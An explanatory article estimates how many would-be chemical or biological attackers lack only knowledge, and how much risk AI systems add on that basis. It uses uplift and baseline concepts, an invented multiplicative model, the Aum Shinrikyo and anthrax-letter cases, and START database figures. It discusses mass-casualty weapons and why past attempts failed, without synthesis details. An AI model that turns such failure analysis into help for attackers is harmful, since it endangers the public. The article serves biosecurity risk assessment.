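# How many would-be attackers lack only the knowledge to make chemical or biological weapons, and what that means for the risk AI adds

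## What does the test ask, and what must a reader know first?

Chemical weapons poison people. Biological weapons use living agents, such as bacteria and viruses, or the poisons that living things produce. States have built both kinds, and a few groups and individuals have used them in terrorist attacks. Governments and AI companies have recently begun to worry that general-purpose AI systems, the kind behind chatbots, could help more people make such weapons. These systems can explain published science, write laboratory procedures and suggest why an experiment failed. How much danger that help adds depends on how many people would carry out a chemical or biological attack and have everything they need except the knowledge of how to do it.

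If hardly any would-be attackers lack only knowledge, even a very knowledgeable AI system adds little to the risk from beginners, but if thousands do, it could be extremely dangerous. Nobody has a reliable count, and history offers little basis for one. In Transformer's early-2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that computer security analysts can study a huge number of successful and failed attacks. For biological attacks, she said, "there are less than a couple dozen throughout all of history", which makes it very hard to say whether knowledge or something else is the real barrier. So few attacks could mean that many people want to attack but cannot, or that almost nobody wants to.

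Many authors reason by asking who lacks only the knowledge to make these weapons. The approach is informal and goes by several names. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, calls it the "de-skilling" narrative and rejects it. She argues that people have told the same story about each new technology since the 1980s, including synthetic biology, DNA synthesis, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. Google DeepMind called it "amateur enablement" in its 2024 safety framework, reasoning that many biological threats lay beyond non-experts because of a "lack of knowledge" (quoted in Karnofsky 2024, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*). Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research institute GovAI, calls it the "proliferation of known skills" and distinguishes it from "novel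 risk", where the most skilled actors gain abilities that nobody had before.

### Basic terms

The examples below all come from one kitchen, since the ideas do not depend on weapons.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanting to do something enough to try it | Deciding to bake a wedding cake instead of ordering one |
| Intent rate | Attempts per million people per year in a given population | How many people in a city of a million try such a cake each year |
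| Capability | Everything a person needs in order to succeed: knowledge, skill, equipment, materials, money, time | A recipe, a practised hand, an oven, flour and a free weekend |
| Explicit knowledge | Knowledge that people can write down and pass on as text, such as facts and protocols | The recipe |
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that usually comes from practice or from a teacher, such as manual technique and judging why an experiment failed | Telling from the feel of the batter that it needs more flour |
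| Baseline | What an attacker could use without the AI system in question, such as search engines, textbooks or other AI models | The cookbooks and videos the baker already has |
| Uplift | The improvement in a person's chance of completing a task with AI, compared with the baseline | Four cakes in ten succeed with cookbooks alone, six in ten with a pastry chef on the phone |
| Marginal risk | The risk with a given AI system available minus the risk without it, everything else staying the same | The extra kitchen fires in the city each year because pastry chefs take calls |
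| Knowledge-limited group | People who would attempt an attack and meet every other requirement, but fail or never start because they do not know how | People who want to bake the cake and have the oven, the flour and the weekend, but not the know-how |
| Capability threshold | A level of AI ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards | A shop that asks for identification once a drink passes a certain strength |

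An experiment that Karnofsky describes shows how uplift differs from marginal risk. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise and tell them to make a particular weapon. Everyone would get basic equipment, search engines and textbooks, and half would also get the AI model. The uplift is the difference in success between the two halves. Nobody could run this experiment, because it would produce real weapons, so researchers substitute harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that work closer to the real thing could also breach national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. Even if the experiment could be run perfectly, the researchers would be supplying the motive, the equipment and the free time. The result would show how much AI helps a person who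 has all three, but not how many such people exist, which marginal risk also depends on.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. A new model may add almost nothing to what rival models already offer the public, while all the models together may add a good deal to what a library offers. A figure for marginal risk therefore means little unless its author names the baseline.

Tacit knowledge is the most troublesome term, because writers define it differently. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, compares it to a grandmother's sense of how much a "pinch" is. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that some of it is unconscious and passes only between people who work side by side for a long time, and that some belongs to whole teams, so no single member has all of it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, use the term far more loosely. In *The Myth of the "Tacit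 Knowledge" Barrier*, they apply it to any know-how that a laboratory experiment requires, and say that much of what an attacker would need is foundational skill. The disagreement affects how to read the question. A person who has read every protocol but still cannot carry one out does not know how, and so belongs to the knowledge-limited group. Whether a chatbot could help that person is a separate matter, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* claims only that AI can help with "some kinds" of tacit knowledge.

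### How harm grows with each kind of weapon

A chemical weapon does harm roughly in proportion to the amount of poison that reaches people. When the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, the attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50, according to Transformer. *Down with the Sickness* (Redlich, 2025) defines toxins as poisons that living organisms naturally produce. They work the same way as chemical weapons because they do not multiply. Anthrax bacteria do multiply inside a victim, but they very rarely pass to anyone else, so the harm is mostly limited to the people the attacker exposed. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. A contagious pathogen is different because each victim can infect others without any further action by the attacker.

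According to Righetti, terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, and most of those attacks involved agents that spread poorly or not at all between people. The epidemics in the historical data he uses killed about 300,000 people on average, with a range from 10,000 to 100 million. Raising the yearly chance of such an epidemic by half a percentage point would therefore add 0.005 × 300,000, or 1,500, expected deaths a year. He estimates that for other biological attacks to kill more than 1,000 people a year, there would have to be more than ten attacks annually, each killing more than a hundred people. He makes one exception, for a well-resourced organisation that produces and disperses anthrax on an industrial scale, but judges this out of reach for individuals.

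The 300,000 figure describes outbreaks that had already grown large, whereas a released pathogen may infect a handful of people and die out. Righetti's model has a separate term for that possibility. Without any discount for it, one additional average epidemic every ten years would mean 30,000 deaths a year, while one additional attack on the scale of Tokyo every ten years would be a tragedy of a size that cities have coped with before. Even with a heavy discount, a few people in the whole world who lack only the knowledge to make a contagious weapon could matter a great deal, and a survey or a crime statistic could easily miss a group that small.

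Chemical and biological weapons therefore need separate counts, and the evidence on them is uneven. Evaluators have paid less attention to AI's chemical risks than its biological ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Who the attackers might be

Righetti sorts possible attackers by skill and money. The least capable group is one to five people with at most an undergraduate degree, who work from a basic set-up at home with $10,000 to $1 million. The next group is one to five scientists with relevant doctorates, the same budget and perhaps the use of a university laboratory. Organised groups may have up to tens of such scientists and as much as $100 million. The largest programmes, which usually involve a state, can spend billions.

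A lone actor here means one person, or a group of up to about five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Lone actors can be experts. Bruce Ivins, whom investigators suspected of sending the anthrax letters, was an army microbiologist. Aum Shinrikyo does not count as a lone actor because too many people worked on its weapons.

A novice is someone without laboratory training in the relevant field, but authors differ on how much education and scientific knowledge a novice has. Karnofsky's novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no deep expertise. Righetti's main case is a graduate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Batalis's *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer that reflects the AI tools of late 2023, describes "scientifically naive" users, who have very basic scientific knowledge or none. A finding about engineering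 graduates may not hold for the much larger number of people who have not studied science since school.

Most of the argument concerns novices because knowledge could make the difference for them. A state that wants a weapon can hire experts, and a virologist already knows much of what a chatbot could explain. Righetti cites a 2024 assessment in which Rose and colleagues estimated that novices had a 0 to 5 per cent chance of succeeding with a pandemic pathogen, and highly skilled individuals 55 to 75 per cent. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and other specialists would dispute the estimate for skilled individuals. If they are roughly right, AI could raise a novice's chances far more than an expert's.

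Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer nonetheless worried more about sophisticated actors, and there is still debate over whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise. These views are partly compatible, since an embittered virologist may be more likely to succeed than an amateur even if AI makes a bigger difference to the amateur. But some of the disagreement is real, because AI might also let skilled people attempt things they could not have managed before. Righetti mostly leaves this possibility out of his estimates, so he treats them as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

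### The expert adviser, and the case for doubt

Karnofsky gives the clearest statement of why novices with AI might be dangerous. He argues that a person with the right expertise could make some chemical and biological weapons on a fairly modest budget and without especially scarce materials. Such an expert might also be able to coach a beginner remotely by regularly exchanging messages, pictures and video. Few people have this expertise, and even fewer also want to use it to make weapons. If an AI model could stand in for the expert, anyone with the intent could have an adviser, and the number of people able to deploy such a weapon would multiply.

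Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wants to attack and that, independently, one in 10,000 has the expertise. Among eight billion people, 8,000 would have the intent and, on average, fewer than one of them would also have the expertise. The 8,000 would still need money, materials, patience and luck, so the number that matters is how many of them have all four.

Karnofsky qualified his argument. When he wrote, researchers were still testing whether remote coaching works, and he thought the best models of 2024 probably could not yet do it. He also accepted that tight controls on key materials might stop even a well-advised attacker. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through his spouse, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since gone further on intent. In an essay that Transformer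 quotes, he feared that there may be a large number of "malicious (but otherwise average) people" whom powerful AI would equip.

The opposite intuition starts from what attackers want. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* (2026), Olvera draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who had decades of laboratory experience. They gave several reasons why biological attacks are rare. One is difficulty, and another is that biological agents make poor weapons, because an attacker cannot time or aim a virus and cannot vaccinate friends and allies without giving the plan away. People who want to cause harm still weigh drawbacks against benefits, and for almost any practical goal a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and easier to control. AI makes those easier too, so Olvera thinks it does not yet much change which weapon an attacker would choose.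 She thinks this could change, for example if economic upheaval left more people disaffected or if automated laboratories reduced the skill required.

Olvera's laboratory experience is good evidence about how hard the work is but weaker evidence about terrorists' motives, though she can also point to a long tradition of cost-benefit thinking in military strategy. Her argument is persuasive for attackers with a political or personal aim, but much less so for someone who wants mass death and may be attracted to a virus because nobody can control it. Righetti observes that a terrorist who wants to kill more than a hundred people has conventional means available, while killing 300,000 plausibly requires a weapon of mass destruction. Much of the dispute between Karnofsky and the practitioners is therefore about how many people want to cause mass death. Olvera includes chemical weapons among the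 things attackers prefer, so her reasoning offers no reassurance about people who would use one if they knew how to make it.

Intent could change as well as capability, though both sides also tend to write as though it were fixed. Batalis suggested in her explainer that the mere belief that a chatbot lowers the barriers could attract people who had assumed biological weapons were beyond them. Such people belong to the knowledge-limited group if they meet the other requirements, but records of past plots would not include them because they have never tried anything.

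## How does the number of people held back by ignorance set the risk AI adds?

A chemical or biological attack succeeds only if the attacker clears several hurdles, so the expected number of successes is a product. It starts with the number of people who want to attack during some period, which is the intent rate multiplied by the population and the length of the period. Some of them give up early. Others persist but cannot get the materials, or the police find them first. The rest still have to know how to make the weapon work. In symbols:

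expected successes = W × P × M × k

Here W is the number of willing people, P is the share of them who persist, M is the share of persistent people who get materials and avoid detection, and k is the share of those remaining who know enough facts and technique. Righetti builds his fitted model from the same kind of chain.

The knowledge-limited group is the people who would clear the first three hurdles but not the last, so its expected size is W × P × M × (1 − k). An AI system that raises k from k₀ to k₁ adds W × P × M × (k₁ − k₀) successes. It therefore gives a fraction (k₁ − k₀) / (1 − k₀) of the group enough knowledge to succeed. Because that fraction cannot exceed one, the size of the group limits the number of extra attacks, however good the AI is, as long as AI changes only knowledge. Marginal risk is the number of extra successes multiplied by the average harm each one does.

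### An invented example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that 100 people in a decade want to make a chemical or biological weapon. A fifth of them persist, and half of those would get the materials without being caught, which leaves ten. If 2 per cent of people in that position know enough to succeed, the expected number of successes is 0.2 a decade, or one every fifty years, and on average 9.8 people lack only the knowledge. If an AI system raises the 2 per cent to 20 per cent, expected successes rise to 2.0 a decade, or one every five years, because AI has given 1.8 of those 9.8 people the knowledge they lacked.

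The table repeats the calculation with scarcer materials and then, separately, with only one willing person.

| Invented case | Willing people per decade | Share who get materials undetected | Knowledge-limited group | Successes without AI | Successes with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Scarce materials | 100 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
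| One willing person | 1 | 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.018 |

AI makes success ten times as likely in every row, but the number of attacks it adds falls from 1.8 a decade to about one every 550 years. A laboratory trial can at best measure the two values of k, so a finding that AI makes novices ten times as likely to succeed would fit all three rows equally well. This is why *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, noting that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks.

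Estimating risk from a trial requires the percentage-point rise in success, because ratios can mislead even within a trial. A rise from 50 to 68 per cent is a 1.36-fold increase, while a rise from 2 to 20 per cent is a tenfold increase. Both are rises of 18 percentage points, and in the starting case each would add 1.8 successes.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, describes a situation like the scarce-materials case in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). It notes that better information may not be enough for someone who cannot get into a laboratory or obtain dangerous materials. The Forum therefore recommends using its threshold for how much AI helps non-experts mainly to decide whether to assess the risk further or add safeguards.

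The number of deaths AI adds also depends on how many people each successful attack kills, which differs between chemical and biological weapons. If each success kills 14 people, as the Tokyo sarin attack did, AI would add about 25 deaths a decade in the starting case and 0.25 with a single willing person. If each success kills 300,000, the average for epidemics in Righetti's data, AI would add 5,400 deaths a decade even with a single willing person, before adjusting for releases that die out.

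### How strictly to take "only"

We often can't tell which hurdle stopped somebody. A person who gives up after three months of failed experiments looks impatient, but with better advice the experiments might have worked and the person might have carried on. If AI doubled the share of people who persist, as well as raising k to 20 per cent, the starting case would produce 4.0 successes instead of 2.0. The original 9.8 would not include the extra people, because they had apparently failed for lack of patience.

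Many of the experts Righetti interviewed compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. No single barrier blocks every attempt, and removing one does not make success certain. Removing one makes less difference where the others are strong, and removing two multiplies the effect. When materials are scarce, raising knowledge tenfold adds 0.18 successes a decade, and so does making materials ten times easier to get without raising knowledge. Doing both adds 1.98, more than five times the sum of the separate effects. That is about twice the number of people who lacked only knowledge, because most of those who benefit lacked both knowledge and materials. If AI helps with planning and logistics as well as science, counting only the people who lack nothing but knowledge will therefore understate the risk it can add.

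The number of steps an attack requires also affects who is likely to carry it out. *Who Should We Fear More*, a modelling paper on biological risk, assumes many weak actors and a few powerful ones, each of whom must pass a series of independent steps. When there are many steps, the likely perpetrator is powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. For example, suppose weak actors outnumber powerful ones by 100 to one, and that a weak actor passes each step half the time and a powerful one 95 per cent of the time. Over ten steps, powerful actors succeed about six times as often in total as weak ones. Over three steps, weak actors achieve nearly fifteen times as many successes as powerful ones. An AI system that removed whole steps could move much of the danger from experts to beginners.

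The shares in the formula may also come from different kinds of people. Several of Righetti's reviewers pointed out that someone who succeeds in the laboratory is probably unusually able or determined, and so more likely than average to manage the practical side too. This would not hold if laboratory success were mostly luck. People taught by AI may be less resourceful than real experts, and if they get materials undetected half as often as the starting case assumes, AI adds 0.9 successes instead of 1.8. But the most capable beginners probably learn the most from a chatbot, and they would also be the best at the other steps. A trial cannot show which effect is larger, because its volunteers don't have to obtain the laboratory or the materials themselves.

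Willingness to attempt an attack may depend on knowledge. Righetti observes that a person who expects a year's work and a 1 per cent chance of success is less likely to start than one who expects three months' work and a 20 per cent chance. If most would-be attackers expect to fail, records of past attempts cover only the few who tried anyway. Public databases also miss some attempts, such as plots that people abandoned or that the police stopped without publicity.

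AI could add much more risk if it also makes more people willing to attack. Suppose it doubles the number of willing people to 200 as well as raising k to 20 per cent. Successes rise from 0.2 to 4.0, so AI adds 3.8 instead of 1.8, and more than half of the increase comes from people whom a count of the willing before AI would have missed. Righetti's main AI scenario similarly doubles the intent rate among science graduates. If AI instead doubles the number of willing people only by making them believe that the weapons have become easier to make, and k stays at 2 per cent, successes still double, from 0.2 to 0.4. Batalis raised this possibility, but she also stressed that making a biological agent takes hands-on laboratory experience as well as information, which would stop many of the newcomers.

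How much more willing people would become depends on why they hold back now. Better advice could change the minds of those put off by the likelihood of failure, but it would do little to change the minds of those who reject a virus because it can't be targeted, one of the reasons Olvera's interviewees gave for why attacks are rare.

Finally, some of the people AI enables would otherwise have attacked with a different weapon, and in those cases the added harm is only the difference between the two attacks. Someone who kills 14 people with a nerve agent instead of 10 with a bomb has added four deaths. The switch could even save lives. If the bomb had a 50% chance of working and the nerve agent 20%, expected deaths would fall from 5 to 2.8. Attackers do switch weapons. Righetti mentions that Aum Shinrikyo turned to sarin after failing several times with biological agents. If better advice had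 made those attempts succeed, the added harm would have been the toll of the biological attacks minus the toll of any sarin attacks they replaced. Substitution is therefore a strong reason to discount estimates for chemical weapons and non-contagious agents. It hardly affects estimates for contagious agents, where it might mean subtracting 10 deaths from 300,000.

### Compared with what?

The value of k without AI depends on what attackers could already use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework for risk assessment around this comparison. An open foundation model is a general-purpose AI model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download. An analyst who follows the framework takes six steps:

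1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The study on biological risk did not assess the existing risk and gave no evidence that open models added to it. The team concludes that such studies fail on their own to show an increase in risk, but does not conclude that they are wrong.

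Governments and suppliers can lower M while AI raises k, so AI can add risk even if the number of successful attacks stays the same. In the starting case, controls that cut M, the share of people who get materials, from 0.5 to 0.05 would exactly cancel a tenfold rise in k, leaving 0.2 successes a decade. With the same controls and no AI, there would be only 0.02, so AI would still account for 0.18 successes a decade.

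Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including existing technology, closed models that people can use only through the developer, and hypothetical alternatives. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper, contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It recommends that developers state which one they use, because each new model can look safe against a post-AI baseline while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

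In the invented example, suppose k rises from 2 to 20 per cent over nine successive models, each adding two percentage points. Each model adds 0.2 successes a decade compared with the one before it, and the ninth raises the total by only 11 per cent. Together the nine add 1.8 successes a decade, yet a company could approve them all without anybody deciding that 1.8 was acceptable. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "boiling frog" dynamic.

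If two companies release equally capable models at the same time, and either model alone would raise k to 20 per cent, each company can argue that its model adds nothing because the other would have the same effect without it. Together, the models still add 1.8 successes. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who has spent time in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold every owner liable anyway.

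The claim that a second model adds no risk also assumes that attackers know the first model can help them, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely, since models may have complementary strengths. A would-be attacker might simply use the best-known chatbot, so weaker safeguards on it could add risk even if a more obscure model were already as dangerous.

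Developers use inconsistent baselines to measure the risk AI adds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review of the field. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk without any language models, estimated from historical rates, case studies and expert review. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some companies' thresholds compare a model with the online resources of a fixed year, and others with whatever tools are available at the time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new model with its rivals can be valuable for a decision about a single release, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in the overall risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies also included the models they expect from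 competitors in the baseline, each might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

The pre-AI baseline is the right one for measuring how much danger AI adds as a whole, and the invented example uses it. But it becomes more hypothetical every year, because as AI becomes part of ordinary search and study, it will be harder to find out what a person could have done without it. A baseline of current tools makes sense for a company deciding on one release, but only if somebody else keeps track of the total danger AI has added. Open models make this tracking more urgent, because a developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. Once such a model has raised k, k stays raised, and every later model looks less significant when measured against current tools.

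### What each answer would imply

Suppose again that AI can teach about 18 per cent of the knowledge-limited group, as in the starting case.

If ignorance alone holds back only about one person a century, AI adds one success roughly every 550 years. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes that, in principle, safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, counting the delay or loss of AI's benefits as a cost. With so few people, expensive safeguards against beginners would probably fail that test for chemical weapons and non-contagious agents. For contagious agents, the result would be less clear and would depend on how often a release grows into an epidemic. AI might still be dangerous in the hands of experts or states, which a count of beginners does not cover.

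If ignorance held back only a handful of people each decade, say five, AI would add about 0.9 successful attacks a decade, or one every eleven years. Chemical attacks at that rate would be a serious addition to terrorism, though not on a new scale. Attacks with a contagious agent could be among the largest risks that AI poses. Ten years without a successful attack after capable AI arrives would be weak evidence of safety, because even if there were one success a decade on average, more than a third of decades would pass without one, assuming attacks happened independently.

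If fifty would-be attackers a year lacked only knowledge, AI would add about nine successful attacks annually, and the danger would soon be obvious. Righetti expects that society would strengthen its defences after the first few attacks, which would limit the damage from chemical weapons and non-contagious agents. But the first successful attack with a contagious agent might be catastrophic, so safeguards would have to be in place beforehand.

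A group that large is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with the history of biological attacks. If 2 per cent of people who met every other requirement already knew how to make a biological weapon, fifty a year without the knowledge would imply about one success a year even without AI. There have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, which is far below that rate. Either the group is much smaller, or far fewer than 2 per cent know enough, or most of the fifty never start because they expect to fail. In the formula, there are (1 − k) / k people who lack only knowledge for every expected success. That is 49 people if k is 2 per cent and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent. We therefore can't infer much about the size of the group from the number of past successes without evidence about why other attempts failed.

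## What stopped past attackers, with chemical and with biological weapons?

Few attempts have gone far enough, and left enough evidence, for anyone to work out why they failed. Aum Shinrikyo's are the best documented, and because the cult worked on chemical and biological weapons in the same few years, the two efforts can be compared. The cult had plenty of people and money. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995, and Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

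### Aum's two programmes

Much of what outsiders know about the programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed former members of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek worked on the early stages of the research.

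Aum began with a bacterial toxin in 1990 and moved on to anthrax in 1992. It sprayed what it made at targets that included the Japanese parliament and two American naval bases. As far as anyone knows, no one fell ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never had a strain capable of doing harm, but he calls the failure "over determined". Even with a harmful strain, Aum would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, it would almost certainly have exposed its own members, and its methods of spreading the material were so crude that few outsiders would have become ill.

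Some of this was ignorance. The man in charge had trained on viruses and was trying to grow bacteria, which, Danzig said when the study came out, takes "a hands-on feel". An experienced bacteriologist could have taught him a good deal. But Aum also sprayed its toxin despite having evidence that it didn't work. The toxin had not harmed mice in tests, and a member who fell into a vat of it nearly drowned but showed no sign of poisoning. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the study's launch, the leaders who ran the weapons projects often exaggerated their progress to win favour with the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara.

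Fear of the police also set back Aum's weapons work. Bleek writes that the cult avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria, presumably because it thought investigators could trace a purchase. When police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land deal, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, although the police knew nothing about the weapons. Danzig's team found that even occasional or merely anticipated police action severely disrupted the work, although the team called the police's pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax" (summary reproduced in Wittes, 2011, *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*).

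Better knowledge might therefore have got Aum past its first obstacle, but it probably would not have been enough to produce a working biological weapon. According to Bleek, Asahara concluded from Aum's failure that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

The cult's chemical programme went much better. A member with a master's degree in organic chemistry led the work on sarin, and the cult could buy the equipment and materials it needed on the open market. "If you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe," Danzig said of chemical weapons. It also helped that Japan had no law specifically banning the production of poison gas.

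Releasing the sarin was harder than making it. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) describes three attacks. In March 1994 the cult tried to kill the leader of a rival sect, but its sprayer malfunctioned and contaminated the operators. In June the cult killed seven people in Matsumoto, and in March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Transformer that the cult had not worked out where and how to release the sarin. According to the article, the cult could have killed hundreds of people in Tokyo, and possibly thousands, if it had dispersed the sarin as it first planned.

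Aum does not count as an attacker that lacked only the knowledge to make sarin, because it knew how to make sarin and killed people with it. Good advice could still have made each attack much deadlier. A count of successful attacks would miss that added risk.

### Attackers who knew enough for what they tried

In 1984, members of an Oregon commune who followed the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella to influence a local election. Hundreds of people fell ill and nobody died. The group had all the knowledge it needed for its plan, which was to make voters ill rather than kill them. An expert adviser might have helped them carry out a deadlier attack, but only if they had wanted to.

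The attack almost went unrecorded. Public health investigators at first got the cause of the outbreak wrong, and the police eventually proved that the contamination was deliberate. According to *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a survey of cases that Carus has revised several times, the first official account appeared only in 1997.

Olvera's list includes only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. If investigators were right to suspect Bruce Ivins, whom no court ever tried, the attacker was an anthrax specialist, and a chatbot could have taught him little. Bleek says that the letters and Aum's programme are the only two known attempts by anyone other than a state to make and spread anthrax or any other airborne biological weapon. Aum failed despite being rich, while the letters killed people. Expertise probably explains some of that difference,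 but Ivins's job at an army laboratory also gave him dangerous bacteria, proper equipment and a good reason to be working with them. Aum had none of these, so we can't tell from two cases how much of the difference came from Ivins's knowledge and how much from his job.

Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had money, recruits and, at times, territory. Righetti cites an estimate that al-Qaeda took in about $30 million a year and spent less than $1 million on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both had their scientists work on chemical weapons and non-contagious agents such as anthrax. Islamic State later used chemical weapons, including chlorine and sulfur mustard, in multiple attacks in Iraq and Syria, according to the Potomac Institute, an American research organisation. Neither group is known to have carried out a successful biological attack.

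Righetti gives two possible reasons why the two organisations did not pursue contagious diseases. An epidemic might kill the people they claimed to fight for, and the work is difficult. Knowledge would help with the difficulty but not with the danger to their own side. If that danger stopped them, neither organisation belonged to the knowledge-limited group for contagious weapons, however little its scientists knew about them. Either could still have belonged to it for anthrax, which is not contagious.

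### What the databases count

Researchers at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keep the largest public record of such plots, the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) Event Database. It goes back to 1990, draws only on public sources and, according to START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal*, covers only ideologically motivated events. Some of these events are very slight. The lowest category, "plot/pursuit", starts with a group discussing whether to seek or use an agent, according to an article in War on the Rocks that maps the data. Possession and use are separate categories.

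Righetti describes the entries as attempts to obtain a weapon and counts these successes among them:

| Attempts recorded | Number | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weapons, all attackers | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| Biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Lone individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Lone individuals with biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

If the biological cases are subtracted from the totals, lone individuals succeeded in 11 of 34 attempts (32 per cent) and everybody else in 226 of 417 (54 per cent). Belonging to an organisation seems to have helped a good deal with these weapons, most of which were chemical. It made no visible difference with biological agents, where lone individuals succeeded 21 per cent of the time and everybody else 20 per cent. These numbers are small, and "everybody else" includes some unidentified attackers. Still, if a shortage of people and money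 were the main obstacle to biological weapons, groups ought to have done better than individuals.

Lone individuals also chose biological agents much more often, in 59 per cent of their attempts compared with 16 per cent of everybody else's. This doesn't mean most of them were trying to start epidemics, because many biological attacks use toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. About half of all biological events involved a toxin in *Foundational Datasets* (Binder 2025), START's own report on a slightly later version of the database. No biological attack or attempted attack recorded since 2011 has involved anything other than a toxin.

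It is also unclear what a "success" in the table achieved. Binder's version has 593 events, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and his success rates are the share of events that got that far. For biological agents this gives 28 out of about 132, very close to Righetti's 26 out of 130, so the two are probably counting nearly the same thing. If so, a success means that somebody used or tried to use an agent, whether or not it worked, and would include Aum's harmless sprayings.

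Carus, using a different method, researched more than 270 alleged cases of the illicit use of biological agents in the twentieth century. He defined bioterrorism as the use, or threatened use, of these agents for political, religious, ecological or other ideological ends. He found 54 alleged terrorist cases but could substantiate only 27. Righetti takes a narrower count from the same work: of 14 cases of terrorists who were interested in a biological weapon, eight acquired an agent. That rate, 57 per cent, is nearly three times the rate in the START data, and Righetti considers it too high for the weapons he is concerned with. Acquiring a bacterium or a toxin is only one step towards a weapon, and Carus's cases were not specifically about viruses. The sample is also so small that two fewer acquisitions would lower the rate to 43 per cent.

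### Which attempts go missing

An attack that injures people usually makes the news, while a failed experiment usually doesn't, so databases like these overstate how often attackers succeed. No one knows how large the error is. If, for illustration, two more biological attempts had failed in private for each of the 104 recorded failures, the success rate would fall from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. Some covert attacks must also go unnoticed, as the Oregon poisoning nearly did, but a large one would be hard to miss.

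Police also keep some plots secret. Righetti found only about eight public incidents involving the toxin ricin in the United States this century, roughly one every three years, but some of the specialists he spoke to strongly believed there were more than ten attempts a year. Differences between countries distort the figures too. The United States accounts for about a fifth of all events in START's database. Americans are even more prominent in START's companion database of individual attackers, and Binder thinks the most likely reason is the relative openness of American courts.

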